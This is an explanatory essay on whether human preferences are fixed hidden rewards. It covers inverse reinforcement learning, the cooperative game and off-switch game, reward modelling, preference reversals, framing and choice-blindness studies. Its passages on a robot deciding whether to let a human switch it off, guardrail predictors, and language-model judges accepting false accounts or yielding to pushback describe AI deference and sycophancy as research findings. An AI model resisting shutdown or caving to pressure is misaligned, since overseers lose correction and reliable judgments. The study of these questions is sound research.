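# Constructed and Changing Human Preferences and the Model of a Fixed Hidden Reward

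## The model of a fixed hidden reward

Many designs for AI systems that serve people treat what a person wants as a fixed fact that nobody can observe directly but that a system can work out from the person's choices and feedback. For example, an assistant that orders someone's lunch might have to infer whether the user cares more about health or taste. On Monday the user picks a lentil salad over a cheeseburger, on Tuesday grilled fish over pizza, and on Wednesday fried chicken over soup. The assistant concludes that the user probably cares more about health, attributes the chicken to chance, and orders healthy lunches from Thursday on.

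Statisticians, economists and AI researchers can formalize this reasoning, and systems in daily use rely on versions of it. It assumes that the user had a settled balance between health and taste before Monday, and that the three lunches revealed it. But decision researchers have gathered considerable evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it, that the form of the question affects the answer, and that preferences change over time, sometimes because of the system that serves them. How much this evidence weakens the inference model depends on which part of the model it contradicts.

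### From choices to a hidden quantity

A latent variable is a quantity in a probabilistic model that is inferred from its effects rather than observed directly, as a doctor infers an infection from a fever. Here the latent variable describes what the user wants. A reward function scores outcomes or actions by how much a person wants them, and a reward parameter is the number, or list of numbers, that picks out one reward function from a family. For example, suppose every meal has a health score and a taste score, and the user's reward for a meal is θ × health + (1 − θ) × taste. Then θ is the reward parameter, and each value of θ between 0 and 1 gives a different reward function.

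To learn about θ from lunches, the assistant needs an observation model, an assumed rule that links θ to the choices, ratings or prices a person gives. The simplest rule would be that people always choose the option with the higher reward. But then a single fried chicken would rule out "health" for good, so most work in this area uses the Boltzmann choice rule, under which people choose better options more often, with a set amount of randomness. For a choice between A and B it reads

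P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))).

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and as β grows the person picks the better option almost every time. When β times the difference in reward is about 1.39, the person picks the better option 80% of the time, and doubling the difference raises this to 94%. Under this rule, people make mistakes mainly when the two rewards are close. The probabilities depend only on β times the difference in reward, so doubling every reward while halving β doesn't change them.

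The randomness need not mean that people make mistakes. Economists have their own methods for inferring preferences from sequences of choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that these methods arrive at the same formula. In the economists' version, the person always picks the best option, but based on things the observer cannot see, such as the soup being cold, so the choices look random to the observer. In both versions, the person has a stable underlying reward, and departures from it carry no information about what the person wants.

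The last part of the model is Bayesian updating, which revises beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose the assistant considers only two reward functions, "health" and "taste", gives each a prior probability of 0.5, and assumes that 80% of answers match the true one. It has seen two choices for health and one against. If "health" is true, the probability of those three choices is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If "taste" is true, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The priors are equal and cancel, so the posterior probability of "health" is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8.

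The two opposed answers cancel exactly, so the assistant ends up where a single answer for health would have left it. Only the surplus of choices for one option over the other affects the posterior. If the user makes a hundred choices, seventy for health and thirty for taste, the surplus is forty and the odds in favour of "health" exceed 10²⁴ to one, even if all thirty choices for taste fell on Fridays. If the user picks the healthy meal ten times running and then the tasty one ten times running, the posterior returns to 0.5. A friend who had watched those twenty lunches would say that the user had stopped preferring healthy food. The assistant cannot reach that conclusion however many lunches it sees, because both of its hypotheses assume that the user's preference is fixed.

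### Methods that use this form

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and the system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of a person or an expert and infers which reward function that behaviour maximises, exactly or approximately. The method is appealing because people can often show what they want when they cannot write it down as a formula. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, covering trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16–24%. Treating preferences as a hidden quantity can therefore work, at least for a narrow and frequently repeated decision. Rawat and Rust also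 describe a persistent difficulty, the identification problem, which is that several different reward functions can account for the same behaviour equally well.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having a robot watch people, learn their reward function and act on it. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning might learn to want coffee itself, when it should want the owner to get coffee. The second is more fundamental. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were watching, but someone who wants a robot to learn would slow down, explain, and show it where the spare coffee is.

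Their remedy is a game for two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. At the start, the game draws a state of the world and a value of θ, which determines the reward, from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players act and observe each other's action, and the state of the world changes. The definition describes θ as "static reward parameters" and includes no rule for changing θ during the game. The authors prove that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its belief about θ.

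In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the human values paperclips relative to staples, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. She first makes two items, in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her θ is 0.52, so she very slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes she chose this way learns only that θ is above one half, guesses 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a sign that she is near the middle, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. She therefore has a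 reason to teach the robot without anyone adding teaching as a separate goal, but this only works if she knows her own θ well enough to plan what to make.

That requirement has proved harder to drop than the requirement of rationality. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve such games, which also lets the designer model a human who does not act rationally. But the method relies on the human having full information, including θ, so she always knows what her preferences are, even if she acts badly on them.

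Reward modelling from human feedback applies the same form to judgments about an AI system's own behaviour. Developers show people two outputs and ask which is better. A neural network, the reward model, gives each output a score, and training adjusts the network to make the observed judgments as likely as possible under the Boltzmann rule. The network's parameters serve as θ. A second round of training then pushes the AI system towards outputs that score highly. Reward modelling usually produces a single network rather than a belief over many values of θ, and the system optimises that network's scores as though they were the person's reward.

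### Why uncertainty about θ leads to deference

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped develop the cooperative game, has argued that this last step is a mistake. He proposes that an AI system should have the single aim of serving human preferences and should remain uncertain about what they are. He expects such a system to let people correct it or switch it off without being specifically instructed to.

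*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a second game that makes the argument precise. A robot has a plan but does not know the plan's value to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks that the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows the plan's value and chooses rationally, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one does not, so waiting is worth 8 on average. The robot therefore does better by letting the human decide whether to switch it off, and its only reason for doing so is to increase her reward.

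If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative. The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain about U.

People make mistakes, so the robot has to weigh its own uncertainty against the chance that the human is wrong. Suppose the human in the example just given answers correctly with probability q, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth 12q − 4, which is better than acting at once only if q is above two thirds. If the robot learns more and becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, the human must be right about 98% of the time for waiting to be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a Boltzmann model of the human, who errs mostly when little is at stake (in their formula β divides the reward, so a larger β means more noise),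 and find the same trade-off. Their example is a self-driving car carrying a toddler, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

Later analyses have kept the game's basic structure but changed the details. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best action for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, on the grounds that the original's bell-curve beliefs and Boltzmann errors are usually unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot has to estimate the human's utilities from the preferences she communicates. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the toddler example shows that uncertainty is not always enough.

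If θ never changes and the robot keeps learning, its uncertainty tends to disappear, and with an error-prone human its reason to defer can disappear too. The robot gains from waiting only because the human's decision is evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if she pressed the switch at random, regardless of the plan's value, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options. When a person's answer depends partly on how the robot describes the plan, it is still evidence about U, but weaker evidence.

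### A predictor with no goals of its own

Some designs reason about latent variables without aiming to maximise a hidden human reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that training by reward, including rewards learned from human ratings, can produce systems with goals that nobody intended. They propose a "Scientist AI" that is designed to have no goals. It generates theories to explain its data and answers questions with probabilities.

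The latent variables in this proposal are mostly facts about the world. When a text contains the claim X, the system observes only that someone wrote X. Whether X is true is a latent variable, one possible cause of the writing among others, such as the author's intentions. The system should therefore stay uncertain about human intentions too, and Bengio and colleagues credit the idea of acting conservatively under such uncertainty to earlier work by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others. They would use the predictor as a guardrail around other AI systems. Given a safety rule in ordinary language, the predictor estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one plausible interpretation of the rule, and the action is blocked if that probability is too high.

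*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats preferences more explicitly, by separating statements of fact from records of what people have said. "Red is the best color" looks like a claim about the world but expresses a preference, so it enters the data as the fact that a certain person said it. This avoids taking a side on whether such statements can be true or false, and the paper's accuracy argument covers only statements that can. The paper adds that even if moral claims do have truth values, there is no guarantee that the system will find them. Claims about harm are treated as factual hypotheses. The predictor estimates how probable specific harms are if an answer is given, and the surrounding software withholds the answer if it would make those harms too much more likely than giving no answer would. The safety result is a mathematical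 bound that holds under stated assumptions about training, and the step that would sort facts from utterances is so far only a list of requirements.

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues from LawZero, which is building the system, describes human values as "notoriously difficult to specify, subject to revision, and far from universally shared". The predictor has no θ to maximise, so it does not need those values to be fixed, but someone still has to write the safety rule that the guardrail interprets.

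### Four assumptions

The fixed hidden reward model is the assumption that a person has one unchanging θ, which exists before anyone asks them a question and causes all their answers. It consists of four claims, each of which appears in the Boltzmann rule or in the definition of the cooperative game. The third implies the fourth, but the fourth can hold without the third, since a person's tastes may change with age without any machine influencing them.

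1. θ exists before the question. The game draws θ before the first move and the human sees it at once, so that her answers express something already there.
2. θ does not depend on how someone puts the question. The Boltzmann rule contains the rewards of the two options and nothing about wording or procedure, which leaves no room for preference reversals, in which a person ranks A above B under one procedure and B above A under another.
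3. θ does not change. The state of the world gets a new value at every step, while θ keeps the value it had at the start.
4. The AI does not change θ. The robot's actions affect the world and the reward that both players collect, but never θ itself, a restriction that Dynamic Reward MDPs (models of sequential decisions in which an AI's actions can influence the person's reward function) remove.

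## How the way of asking changes the answer

The assumption that θ does not depend on how someone asks the question is the easiest of the four to test. Researchers ask people for the same preference in two ways and compare the answers. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of the first decades of this work, divides the assumption into two principles.

Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. Choosing between two options and naming a price for each are equivalent, because someone who would rather have A than B should also demand more money to give A up. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the options yield the same preference order. The labels "90% lean" and "10% fat" describe the same meat, so a shopper who prefers the meat to a piece of fish under one label should prefer it under the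 other.

Slovic compares preferences with weight. A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier, a sliding scale weighs one object at a time, and both always give the same order. If preferences behaved like weights, a designer could treat choices, ratings and prices all as evidence about one θ.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tried to get people to choose one bet but put a higher price on another. They had noticed in earlier work that the chance of winning most influenced which bet people chose, while the amounts of money most influenced the prices people gave. So they paired bets that offered a likely but small win with bets that offered a less likely but larger one. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1,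 while the "$ bet" gave a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. The average payoffs were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

In the first of three experiments, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and stated the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. These bets were imaginary. The second experiment used 49 pairs and asked for the highest price people would pay to play. In the third, 14 people received long individual instructions, made every decision three times with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets for money.

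| Experiment | People analysed | Price requested | After choosing the P bet, priced the $ bet higher | After choosing the $ bet, priced the P bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real money | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers would produce some inconsistency too, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether error alone could explain the figures. Suppose each person has one true order for each pair, the P bet is truly the better one with probability p, and people misreport their order at one constant rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a and d be the shares of answers that favour the P bet both times and the $ bet both times, and let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The model then implies

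p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side can never exceed 0.25, but the three experiments give values between about 0.27 and 0.32. At p = 0.5, where the left side comes closest to these values, the two kinds of reversal would have to be equally common. In the first experiment, one kind made up 42.5% of all answers and the other 3.1%. People reversed even when they cared about the choice. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4, and their average rating after choosing the P bet was 3.10 when they went on to reverse and 3.06 when they did not.

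The test rules out constant error rates, but not every possible pattern of error. *Preference Reversals* (2010), an article on the effect of money in these experiments, likewise describes the 1971 pattern as inconsistent with stable preferences plus simple errors.

Reversals can cost money. In the first experiment, people priced the $ bets on average $3.56 above what they were worth and the P bets 7 cents below. For the pair above, that would mean a price of $7.50 for the $ bet and $3.88 for the P bet. Someone who holds to those prices but would rather play the P bet can buy the $ bet for $7.50, swap it for the P bet, sell that for $3.88, and end up $3.62 poorer without having played either bet. The cycle can then repeat. The experimenter explained this "money pump" to participants in the third experiment who would not give up their reversals. Of the eleven people he interviewed, six changed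 an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers expressed how they really felt. One participant explained that choosing and pricing had given him "two different perspectives on the problem".

Laboratory students might be unusually bad at gambling, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested patrons at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they report that the patrons reversed their preferences too, including for bets that lost money on average. In a typical pair described by Slovic, both bets were worth nine chips on average, at 25 cents a chip. People chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the P bet asked a higher price for the $ bet.

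This result threatened economics more than psychology, because economic theories treat choices and prices as two measures of the same preferences. David Grether and Charles Plott responded with *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), which reports a series of experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier studies and tried to avoid them in their own. The reversals persisted even though Grether and Plott paid participants for their decisions, let them say they were indifferent, checked whether they were bargaining when they named a price, and had economists run the experiments in case participants behaved oddly around psychologists.

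### Circular preferences or mismatched prices

A reversal alone does not show which part of the theory has failed. Someone who chooses the P bet and prices the $ bet higher might have preferences that run in a circle, or might give prices that do not match their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell these apart by adding a sum of cash that lies between the two prices. In the example, that could be $5.50. The person now also chooses between the cash and each bet, and there are four possible results:

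- They take the $ bet over the cash and the cash over the P bet. Their prices match their choices, but they prefer the P bet to the $ bet, the $ bet to the cash, and the cash to the P bet. Their preferences are intransitive.
- They take the cash over both bets. They asked $7.50 for the $ bet but would give it up for $5.50, so they overpriced it.
- They take both bets over the cash. They would have sold the P bet for $3.88 but will not give it up for $5.50, so they underpriced it.
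- They take the cash over the $ bet and the P bet over the cash, so they mispriced both.

Reversals occurred at the usual rate of 40% to 50%. Only 10% of them were intransitive, and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the $ bet alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the total.

This result is less damaging to the fixed hidden reward model than widespread intransitivity would have been. A reward function gives every option a number, which puts the options in a consistent order, so no θ could describe intransitive choices. Mismatched prices still allow a consistent order within each procedure, but a designer then has two orders and must decide which of them, if either, expresses what the person wants. Slovic warns against treating the word "overpricing" as an answer to that question, because it means only that a price was too high compared with a choice, and the choice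 might be the one that is wrong.

### Scale compatibility and the prominence effect

Two mechanisms could make choices and prices diverge. The first, scale compatibility, affects pricing because a feature of an option carries more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A person pricing the $ bet has to name a dollar amount, so they start from the $16 prize and adjust downwards for the 67% chance of losing $2. A full adjustment would remove about $12, but people stop too early because turning a probability into dollars is hard. For the P bet, the starting point is $4 and the right adjustment is 5 cents, so even a rough adjustment ends up close. The price of the $ bet therefore comes out too high relative to that of the P bet.

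Choosing between bets requires no dollar figure, so the prize loses the advantage it has in pricing. Choice is also subject to the second mechanism, the prominence effect: people give the more important feature more weight when they choose than when they adjust one option to match another in value. (Naming a price is a form of matching, since the person looks for a sum of money as good as the bet.) If the chance of winning seems to matter most, people choose the bet with a 99% chance over the one with a 33% chance. The better chance is also an easy reason to give to themselves or to anyone who asks, and relying on it spares them from working out how many dollars a percentage point is worth.

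A simplified calculation shows how this affects attempts to infer θ. Let a bet's reward be θ × chance of winning + (1 − θ) × prize, with prizes measured as a fraction of $16 and losses ignored. The P bet has a 0.99 chance of winning a prize of 0.25, and the $ bet has a 0.33 chance of winning a prize of 1. The P bet has the higher reward whenever θ is above about 0.53. A person who gives chance a weight of 0.6 when choosing and 0.4 when pricing will therefore choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. An assistant that sees only the person's choices will infer that θ is above 0.53, while one that sees only their prices will infer that it is below. More data will make both assistants more confident.

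Several experiments support the compatibility explanation. If people give payoffs too much weight when pricing because both are in dollars, non-monetary prizes should cause fewer reversals. When Slovic and two colleagues replaced some of the money with prizes such as a week's pass to all the cinemas in town or dinner for two, the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24%. Another team recorded what people looked at on a screen while they answered. People who reversed had spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference. Tversky and colleagues also found reversals without gambles, when they offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. Participants chose the earlier payment 74% of the time but put a higher cash price on the later one 75% of the time.

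The fall to 24% still leaves many reversals that compatibility does not explain, some of which may come from prominence. In the clearest demonstration, respondents compared two road safety programmes, one of which would save more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that would save more lives. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who filled in $40 million for the more expensive programme, for example, would presumably reject it at its actual price of $55 million. Judged this way, only 4% favoured the programme that would save more lives.

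A government would make opposite decisions depending on whether it relied on the 67% or the 4%, yet neither question is misleading. A similar problem affects surveys that ask people what they would pay for environmental improvements. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer, and 41% chose the air but put a higher price on the computer.

### Stakes, experience and repetition

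Higher stakes have done little to remove preference reversals. *Preference Reversals* compares the 1971 experiments with the Las Vegas study and the work of Grether and Plott, both of which used real incentives, and reports that overall reversal rates changed little. Later economists raised the payoffs, made the bets in a pair differ in average value, or put the money on the desk in front of the participant. Reversals persisted in all of these studies, though they became somewhat rarer in the last. The casino patrons in Las Vegas also showed reversals, despite their experience with gambling.

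Repeated bidding in a market can reduce preference reversals. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the bet is worth to them. The usual reversals appeared in the first round, with or without money at stake. After five rounds with immediate feedback, bids generally agreed with choices, and the remaining reversals no longer favoured one direction. People who priced bets on their own started out much the same but gave different results by the fifth repetition, so practice alone does not seem to explain the change. Collins and James (2015), who also compare choosing with naming a selling price, credit this work with reducing the reversals that had persisted through Grether and Plott's variations.

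People may be learning from the auction what the bets are worth to them, or they may be learning what other people bid. The agreement between bids and choices does not show which, and the difference matters to anyone who thinks people discover their preferences through experience. In either case, most systems that learn from human feedback collect it in conditions closer to the first round. A person compares two answers once, with no market and no penalty for inconsistency.

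### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known test of description invariance is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The consequences were the same, but only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

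The effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 36 groups totalling more than 6,000 people and found a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original estimate. This is about the difference we would see if 63% chose the certain programme under one description and 37% under the other. Kühberger's *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (1998), a meta-analysis of 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants, found a small to moderate average effect and large differences between experimental designs. A designer should therefore expect wording to change many people's answers to problems of this kind, but not most people's.

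Researchers dispute whether the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the certain programme is better under the first description, and people are right to change their answer. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that the effect disappeared when people were told that exactly 200 would be saved or exactly 400 would die. If he is right, the effect arises partly because people infer different facts from the two descriptions. An AI system would then need a better model of how people understand language, but could keep its assumption about θ.

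McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, gave patients, students and physicians figures on surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Respondents found surgery less attractive when the figures were given as the chance of dying rather than the chance of surviving. The difference was no smaller among the physicians, despite their medical training.

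The Boltzmann rule for a choice between A and B does not account for wording or for the other options available. Yet adding a third option that is inferior can shift people from one of the original two to the other, which researchers call the decoy effect.

### Prices tied to arbitrary numbers

The prize that distorted people's prices in the experiments with bets was part of the bet, but a number unrelated to the goods can also distort prices. In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. Those with digits in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with about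 $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

Whatever their digits, the students still tended to offer more for the better of two wines and more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The title refers to this combination of an arbitrary overall price level and coherent relative prices.

If that is generally true, it is a bigger problem for some uses of the fixed hidden reward model than for others. The Boltzmann rule depends only on differences in reward, so an assistant could still learn from such a person which of two wines to order. But it could not learn whether a keyboard is worth $30 to them, because that requires comparing the keyboard with money, and how much money they treated it as worth depended on their social security number.

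Replications suggest the effect may be smaller than first reported. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found weak effects or none when they used random numbers as starting prices for ordinary goods and bets. The original paper had also reported that an initial figure changed how much people demanded for listening to an unpleasant noise. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated that experiment and found a smaller effect, which they could not reliably distinguish from zero. Arbitrary starting points may move prices under some conditions, but the $16 and $56 are a poor guide to how much. The bets discussed earlier are stronger evidence against procedure invariance.

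### Defending a choice one did not make

Reversals and framing effects show that people can give different answers when a question is asked differently. Other experiments test how firmly people hold an answer once they have given it. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials he used a card trick to hand them the other one. People noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials. In many of the rest, they explained, often in detail, why they had preferred the face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

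*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applies the method to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better response in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a new page. Four of those pages showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected.

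In one case, a participant picked an answer explaining that people linked Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The written justifications suggest that participants remembered more of their original choices than the 9% figure implies. Wu had several language models sort the justifications, without telling them which swaps participants had noticed, and then checked the results by hand. In 21% of the swapped trials, the justification drew on the substituted response, as in the Lucifer case. In 34.5%, it drew on the response the person had chosen, which was no longer on the screen. Another 35.5% were too vague to trace, like "Good response. I like it". So in about a third of the swapped trials, people remembered something about the response they had preferred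 but didn't notice the mismatch or didn't mention it. Some probably assumed that the website was right. In all, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had never objected during the task.

The experiment counts against one version of the assumption that θ exists before the question, in which a person can look up a stored preference and recognise a false report of it. It does not show that 91% of feedback labels are wrong, because an ordinary labelling platform records the first selection and nobody swaps it afterwards. It also does not show that the same person would choose differently if asked again. Wu lists a test of that kind as future work. The participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, but that measures disagreement between people, who may have stable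 and different tastes.

Developers could replace human judges with language models, and Wu's second experiment tests fifteen such models, many of them small or a generation old by 2026. Each model picked the better of two responses and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for picking the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4.1% and 33%. The low rates depended partly on the models' written reasons still being in the conversation. When the conversation showed only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also got significantly worse, though six remained almost perfect. Open disagreement swayed the models far more often than misattribution did. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other response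 was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in in 91.4% of trials.

The third experiment tests how much mislabelling a reward model can tolerate. Wu took about 160,000 pairs of responses that Anthropic had collected from human judges, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen share of them, and trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data. Wu then measured the average gap between the scores that a model gives to the preferred and the rejected response. This gap halved when 16% of the labels were swapped in the smaller model's training data and 33% in the larger's. The models have 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The usual quality check, which is how often a model ranks a pair the way human judges did, fell only slightly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

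The Boltzmann rule explains much of this. Suppose 80% of judges prefer response A to response B, and 30% of the labels are then swapped at random. A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the comparisons. The difference in reward that the rule infers, multiplied by β, drops from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still gets the higher reward. With enough data, random swaps at any rate below one half shrink the inferred differences but do not change the order of the responses.

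A smaller gap can still matter when a system uses the scores to pick its outputs. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the damaged reward models to select the best, and scored the selections with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection declined as the share of swapped labels rose, and was practically zero at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses. The scoring model was also trained on judgments of the same kind, so the comparison measures lost agreement with the original labels and cannot detect errors those labels already contained.

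Swaps that follow a pattern can do more harm than random ones. When Wu swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the signal nearly vanished in both reward models, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Presumably this is because every close comparison then pointed the wrong way, and no correctly labeled close pairs remained to offset them. Language-model judges in the second experiment were also most likely to accept a false account of their choice when their preference was weak. Wording and procedure act like patterned swaps because they push many people's answers in the same direction, so collecting more answers to the same question does not average out their effects.

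## Whether preferences are built on the spot or found by reflection

Someone who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other may have a settled preference that one of the questions distorts, or may have had no preference until asked. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990) compared the possible views to three baseball umpires. One says, "I call them as I see them." On this view, values exist, like body temperature, and people report them as well as they can, possibly with bias. Another says, "I call them as they are", which represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them", which represents the view that people often construct a preference while answering. Tversky and Thaler thought this last view best fitted the research on preference reversals.

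The human in the cooperative game knows her reward parameter θ the way people know the multiplication table. The Boltzmann rule is closer to the body-temperature view, since it assumes that people have a definite reward but make errors in reporting it. Neither model allows for a preference that forms only when the person is asked about it.

People may give inconsistent answers because they report an existing preference with bias or because they construct one on the spot, so inconsistency alone doesn't show which is happening. Observing how their answers change with time, practice or feedback is more informative. If the preference already existed, the answers should settle in the same place whatever kind of practice people had. Constructed answers may also settle, but the result can depend on the process people went through.

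### How people might construct a preference

Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He draws on *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), in which John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argue that people have several methods of deciding and pick one to suit the task, trading accuracy against effort. A person can weigh every feature of every option, or go by the most important feature alone. They can also cancel out features that the options share, ignore small differences, or think of an extra consideration that favours one option. Time pressure and complicated options encourage methods that take less effort.

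How a person decides can change what they choose, even when their priorities stay the same. Suppose someone choosing a flat gives the commute 50% of the weight, rent 30% and daylight 20%. Flat A scores 8 out of 10 for commute and 3 for both rent and daylight. Flat B scores 7 for commute, 7 for rent and 6 for daylight. If the person adds up the weighted scores, B wins by 6.8 to 5.5, but if they are in a hurry and compare only the commutes, they choose A. An assistant that assumes they added up the weighted scores would conclude from this choice that the commute has more than 75% of the weight.

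The prominence effect suggests that people use this shortcut. In an early experiment by Slovic, participants adjusted the statistics of two baseball players until both seemed equally good. When they later chose between the two, they tended to pick the player with the better batting average, which was the more important measure.

Query theory, which dates from 2007, describes how the order in which people think of considerations could affect their preferences. Suppose someone can have a gift voucher today or a larger one in three months. According to the theory, they ask themselves in turn why they should take it now and why they should wait. The reasons they retrieve first make the opposing reasons harder to remember, so they find more reasons for the option they consider first, and the balance of reasons decides their preference. The wording of the choice influences which question comes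 first. People whose voucher is due today, and who consider postponing it, start with reasons for having it now, while people whose voucher is due in three months, and who consider bringing it forward, start with reasons for waiting. The first group therefore ends up less patient, although both face the same two options.

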